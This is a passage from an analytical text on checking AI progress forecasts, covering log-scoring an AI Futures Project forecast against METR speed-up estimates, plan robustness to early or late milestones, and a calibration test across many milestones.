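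Such checks can expose a bad forecast long before its milestone is due. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's estimates for Anthropic that the factor was about 1.7. If so, the August forecast gets a log score below −3.2. The outcome is uncertain, though, since METR's plausible range for the total speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3. The group responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which put the median for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in February 2027. That median therefore comes from simulated futures that the group had considered very unlikely in August.

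Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives such an AI somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the milestone comes later. A median alone is not enough to test a plan against both possibilities.

A forecaster's record on near-term questions mostly tests the early part of their curve. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether machines will ever do the last few tasks. A better test of the probability placed on late dates or "never" would be to ask the same panel about many milestones with a common horizon, such as five years. If the panel is well calibrated and puts an average of 30% beyond the horizon on 50 milestones, about 15 of them should still be outstanding when the horizon passes. This test would be weaker than one with 50 independent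 milestones, because a single ban or breakthrough could decide many of them at once.
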